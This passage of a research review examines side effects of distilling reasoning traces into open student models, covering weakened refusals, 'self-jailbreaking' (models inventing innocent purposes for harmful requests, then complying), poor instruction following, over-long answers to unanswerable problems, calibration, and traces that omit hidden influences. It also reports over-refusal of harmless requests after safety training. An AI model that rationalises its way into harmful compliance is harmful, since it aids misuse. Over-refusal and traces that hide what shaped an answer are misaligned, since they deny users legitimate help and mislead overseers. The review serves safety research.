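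Ward and colleagues' adapter is small enough to make that practical. Researchers could rewrite s1K-1.1 to keep every change of approach but vary the phrasing, with no recurring "Wait" or "Alternatively", and train a second adapter on the result. If a feature in the second adapter still fired wherever a trace abandons an approach, including in new problems, wording would be a poor explanation for it. If the only such features were the ones that fire on "Wait" in the original adapter, and they disappeared when the word was removed, Ma's objection would hold for this student model.

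## Refusals, confidence and other behaviours outside the benchmarks

Distillation also changes behaviours that nobody set out to teach. R1-Distill models refuse fewer harmful requests than comparable chat models, follow instructions less reliably and write at length about questions that have no answer. They state their confidence more accurately. Students trained in open replications share at least the first three behaviours, and anyone can search their published training traces for examples the students could have copied.

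### Four students beside their starting models

Zhao and colleagues compared OpenThinker-7B, OpenThinker-32B, s1.1-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B each with the Instruct model it was trained from. MMLU-Pro and LiveBench test general tasks, though the team left out LiveBench's mathematics, coding and reasoning parts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as ending with a set phrase, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. StrongReject contains plain harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The last two columns give the percentage of requests each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

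| Model | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | MT-Bench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.4 | 36.3 | 67.8 | 7.9 | 95.2 | 10.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 39.0 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 7.3 | 37.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 8.3 | 95.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 58.1 | 45.5 | 54.2 | 8.2 | 46.0 | 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 43.8 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 49.4 | 4.9 |
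| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.5 | 60.3 | 89.8 | 8.1 | 95.6 | 19.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.6 | 54.1 | 76.9 | 8.0 | 89.2 | 28.3 |

All four students follow instructions less well and refuse fewer plain harmful requests than their starting models. The losses are much larger in the open students. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 13 points on IFEval and 6 on StrongReject, while OpenThinker-32B lost 23 and 49. WildJailbreak is less informative because even the starting models refused fewer than 20% of its requests. Small differences on the other tests are unreliable, since two tables in the paper give values up to 1.5 points apart for the same scores.

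DeepSeek's training data included general examples that the open datasets lack, and these may have protected R1-Distill-Llama-70B. But the model is also more than twice the size of the largest open student and comes from a different model family, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B are a better pair for studying dataset size, because they share a starting model and R1 as the teacher. OpenThinker-32B trained on 114 times as many examples and scored higher on all four helpfulness tests, by 17 points on IFEval and 14 on MMLU-Pro. The two models refused similar shares of the StrongReject requests. More mathematics and code therefore didn't worsen the loss of general ability, but it didn't restore refusals. Large losses in instruction following aren't inevitable, since Li, Cao and colleagues' model, trained on 17,000 QwQ traces, lost little.

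Some of the damage comes from how the students use long traces. When GPT-4o condensed s1.1-32B's traces and the student answered from the summaries, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%, above its starting model's 67.1%. GPT-4o may have corrected mistakes while summarising. Zhao and colleagues also tested the student without a second model by cutting off its reasoning at fixed fractions of the trace, and on most tests the best stopping point came before the end. Picking the best of several stopping points exaggerates the gain, though.

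### Weaker refusals without harmful examples

The s1.1 students trained on a thousand science, mathematics and puzzle questions. If none of these is a harmful request, the students can't have learned to comply with such requests by copying examples. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for other causes in s1.1, R1-Distill and several other reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 313 StrongReject requests, the ordinary models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

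These rates are higher than those Zhao and colleagues found. In their test, s1.1-32B failed to refuse about 51% of requests. Yong and Bach used a low threshold when scoring how harmful each answer was, and they limited thinking to 500 tokens. Either choice could account for some of the difference.

Apart from the 70B, the R1-Distill models didn't start from Instruct models, so their low refusal rates may mean that DeepSeek's examples taught them too little about refusing, rather than that reasoning traces weakened an existing tendency to refuse. The s1.1 and OpenThinker students are more useful for studying whether traces weaken refusals, because researchers can test the same model before and after training.

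Yong and Bach found that in many traces the model supplied an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned, and then complied. They call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They searched s1.1's training data for phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

This is good evidence that s1.1 didn't copy these rationalisations word for word. It could still have learned a broader habit of guessing what a question means. A separate study, described below, found that s1.1-32B writes "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" almost eight times per response to ordinary school mathematics problems. If R1's traces often resolve an unclear problem by guessing what its writer intended, a model trained on them might do the same with a harmful request. Someone could check this by labelling such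 guesses in s1K-1.1, however they are worded.

Forgetting is a rival explanation. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning ordinary chat models on harmless data can weaken refusals, apparently by changing weights that refusals depend on. Yong and Bach argue that this does not explain what happens in reasoning models, because over 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models also labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongReject requests "unsafe" when asked, but every request in that test is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. These results rule out only the possibility that the models forgot how to recognise harm, because a model could still do that after losing the habit of refusing.

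Yong and Bach then measured two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, one for complying and one for perceiving a request as harmful. At the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written its trace, the compliance score was already much higher than in the starting model, so the rationalisations can't be the whole cause of the model's compliance. They seem to contribute, since each one raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model write a different sentence at the same point, neither score moved by more than 0.2. Adding the perceived-harm direction back after a rationalisation made the model refuse more often.

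Another way to estimate the trace's contribution is to make the student answer without one. If $R$ is the refusal rate, the share of the lost refusals that return is

$$\frac{R_{\text{no trace}} - R_{\text{trace}}}{R_{\text{starting model}} - R_{\text{trace}}}$$

With Zhao and colleagues' StrongReject results, this calculation gives 87% for OpenThinker-32B, 73% for OpenThinker-7B and 34% for s1.1-32B. Writing a trace seems to account for most of the loss in the OpenThinker students but only about a third in s1.1-32B. The estimate is rough because a prompt that skips the trace also looks more like the starting model's usual format, and that similarity could itself bring back refusals.

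Researchers also disagree about when refusal fails. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that when a poorly aligned reasoning model fails to refuse, its internal refusal score drops abruptly at the last tokens of its reasoning. In the s1.1-7B trace that Yong and Bach plotted, the change built up over several rationalising sentences. Running both measurements on s1.1-7B would show whether these are separate failures.

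The teacher may also affect where models decide to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse? (2025)* found that its results on this carried over between models distilled from the same teacher. R1-Distill models share a teacher and all of DeepSeek's training data, so agreement among them wouldn't show which is responsible. Adding s1.1-32B would help separate the two because it learned from R1 without DeepSeek's general examples.

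### Fifty examples that restore refusals

Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 drawn at random from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 traces that reason about safety policies. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss of accuracy on MATH500 or GPQA Diamond.

About 37% of its safe responses still contained a rationalisation. The added examples therefore mostly changed what the student did after such a sentence.

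Adding 50 ordinary conversations with traces would be a useful control. If they also restored refusals, DeepSeek's general examples could have preserved refusals in R1-Distill-Llama-70B even if few of those examples were refusals themselves. If only the safety traces worked, the number of refusals in DeepSeek's unpublished data would matter much more.

It is also unclear how much safety data a larger dataset needs. Guha and colleagues report that reasoning training weakened the effects of Qwen2.5's safety training too, and they used no safety data for OpenThinker3-7B. Fifty examples might be enough for that model, or the number needed might grow with the dataset. At the same 5% share, OpenThoughts3 would need about 60,000 examples.

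A model trained to refuse more often may also refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe (2026)* trains R1-Distill and Qwen3 models on safety data they generate themselves, and compares this with a simpler method that puts the same fixed trace before every refusal. After the simpler training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of harmless requests. Any experiment that restores refusals in an open student model should also test harmless requests.

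### Instructions attached to mathematics problems

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested instruction following in mathematics, the models' strongest subject. They added one to three instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or avoid commas, to each of 420 problems and checked the responses with a program. The table gives percentages of problems.

| Model | All instructions followed | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions |
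|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 |

s1-32B followed all the instructions about half as often as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its accuracy barely fell when the instructions were present, perhaps because it often ignored them and solved the problem as usual. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 14 points of accuracy. QwQ-32B shows that this cost isn't unavoidable, since it followed instructions almost as often and lost only 2 points.

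R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did better even though only s1-32B began as an Instruct model. DeepSeek's general examples are a likely reason, although the two models differ in many other ways.

In a controlled experiment, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 correct QwQ-32B traces, all for mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B followed every instruction on 67 of the 420 problems before training and on 33 after. The other three models each did so on six to nine fewer problems after training. All four ended with a success rate near 8%, which may be close to what a model would achieve by accident.

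Copying QwQ's style can't be the only cause, because reinforcement learning on the same problem set, without any QwQ traces, also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's result, to 44 problems. Training only on mathematics may be enough to weaken instruction following.

Long traces also weaken instruction following. When Fu and colleagues used budget forcing to prolong R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's thinking, it followed a smaller share of instructions with each increase in length. Repeating the instructions at the end of the trace raised the share of problems on which it followed all of them from 17.1% to 21.7%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 31.7% to 22.4%. The improvement shows that the student had not completely lost the ability to follow instructions, and the distance between the instruction and the answer seems to matter.

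R1 itself often fails to follow instructions about how to reason. *ReasonIF (2025)* tested whether R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, follow instructions about the trace, such as which language to use or how long to make it. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces. Ordinary R1 traces are therefore unlikely to teach a student to follow instructions while it reasons, unless the developer adds examples of this.

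### Long answers to questions that have none

A question can be unanswerable because it lacks a necessary fact. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked that people could no longer solve them. In a simpler test, they paired 300 problem descriptions with questions from other problems. A good response to either kind of problem would point out the fault and stop.

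| Model | Declined, missing number | Tokens, missing number | Tokens, original problem | Declined, mismatched question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 | 246 | 98.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 | 88.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 | 57.0% |
| R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 | 84.3% |

The open student, s1.1-32B, shows the same behaviour as the R1-Distill model, but more strongly. It declined fewer unanswerable questions than its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and wrote over 20 times as much. The length given for it on the original problems, 1,896 tokens, may be wrong, because the paper reports exactly the same length for QwQ-32B there and on a second set of problems. The comparison on unanswerable questions doesn't depend on that figure.

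According to GPT-4o, all of s1.1-32B's traces and 83% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's contained doubts about whether the problem could be solved with a number missing. These doubts usually appeared within the first few steps. The traces then repeatedly returned to the question and proposed different interpretations of it.

The harmful-request experiments had similar results, with the model noting the problem in its trace before going ahead. Both behaviours could come from training on questions that nearly all have answers. The s1 team chose its questions from collections of exams and competition problems, so the student probably trained on hundreds of traces that continued to a solution and few that stopped.

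Yong and Bach's retrained student could be used to test whether refusing harmful requests and declining unanswerable questions share a cause. If the 50 safety traces also made it decline more unanswerable questions, they probably do. The reverse experiment would be to add 50 traces that end by pointing out a missing fact, then measure refusals of harmful requests.

Fan and colleagues showed that imitation can spread the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. R1 declined only 6% of these questions, so about three of the 50 responses would have shown the student how to decline. After fine-tuning, the student wrote longer responses to school mathematics problems, especially unanswerable ones, and declined fewer of them. But results from s1.1-32B suggest that a student may not need such examples. Training another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct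 on 50 R1 responses to answerable questions would show how much the unanswerable ones added.

On the original, answerable problems in the same study, s1.1-32B wrote "Wait" 6.0 times per response, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote it 0.4 times. This may be because the s1 team removed easy questions, although the difference in starting models could also contribute. Either way, s1.1-32B is a poor substitute for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in experiments on how often a model reflects on easy problems.

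### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to answer questions and choose one of ten confidence ranges. They measured the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

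where $n_b$ is the number of answers in range $b$ and $n$ is the total. Lower is better. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, the error was 4.2 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 12.9 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although both answered about 72% correctly. The Instruct model placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two ranges.

Yoon and colleagues report better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons across all the models and tests. That count may be unreliable, since the printed results for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode are identical on every test. One set was probably copied by mistake, but this doesn't affect the R1-Distill result.

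The researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had it state its confidence again to find out which part of the trace helps. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised the error in its stated confidence on TriviaQA to 16.1 points, while removing hedges such as "I think" raised it to 10.9. Both edits also removed a passage about confidence that the researchers had prompted the model to write, but removing that passage alone raised the error only to 6.3. Accuracy stayed close to 73% throughout. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend on competing answers in the trace.

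Better calibration may not require training. When Yoon and colleagues put three R1-Distill traces in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's prompt as examples, its calibration error fell from 13.5 points to 9.1 with no change in accuracy. If a few examples of this style are enough to improve calibration, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B should also be better calibrated than their starting model, but Yoon and colleagues tested neither.

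Using those two students would also remove a weakness in the comparison. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained from the base model, so it may be better calibrated than the Instruct model partly because instruction tuning made the Instruct model overconfident. s1.1-32B was trained from the Instruct model, so any improvement over that model must come from training on R1's traces or from how the student uses them. Researchers could then search the thousand traces for stated probabilities. Finding none would suggest that better calibration is a side effect of exploring alternatives.

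### Influences that the trace omits

A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting option B, and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer but goes unmentioned in the trace. None of the comparisons above includes such a test. Yoon and colleagues' edits show that changing the trace changes the stated confidence, but an answer can also depend on something outside the trace.

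Zhao and colleagues' safety labels provide some indirect evidence. On WildJailbreak, R1-Distill-Llama-70B combined a safe trace with an unsafe answer in 8.5% of cases, and OpenThinker-32B did so in 1.4%. Fewer than 2% of OpenThinker-32B's traces were safe, so its lower rate doesn't show that its traces are more complete. A safe trace followed by an unsafe answer also doesn't prove a hidden influence, since the model could have added the unsafe details only when it wrote the answer.

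The hint test would be easy to run on s1.1-32B and its starting model. Researchers could search s1K-1.1 for questions that suggest an answer and see whether R1 mentions the suggestion. If the dataset has no such questions, the student can't have learned to leave hints unmentioned by copying examples. Researchers could then add 50 traces that openly discuss a hint, retrain the student and test it on other kinds of hints.
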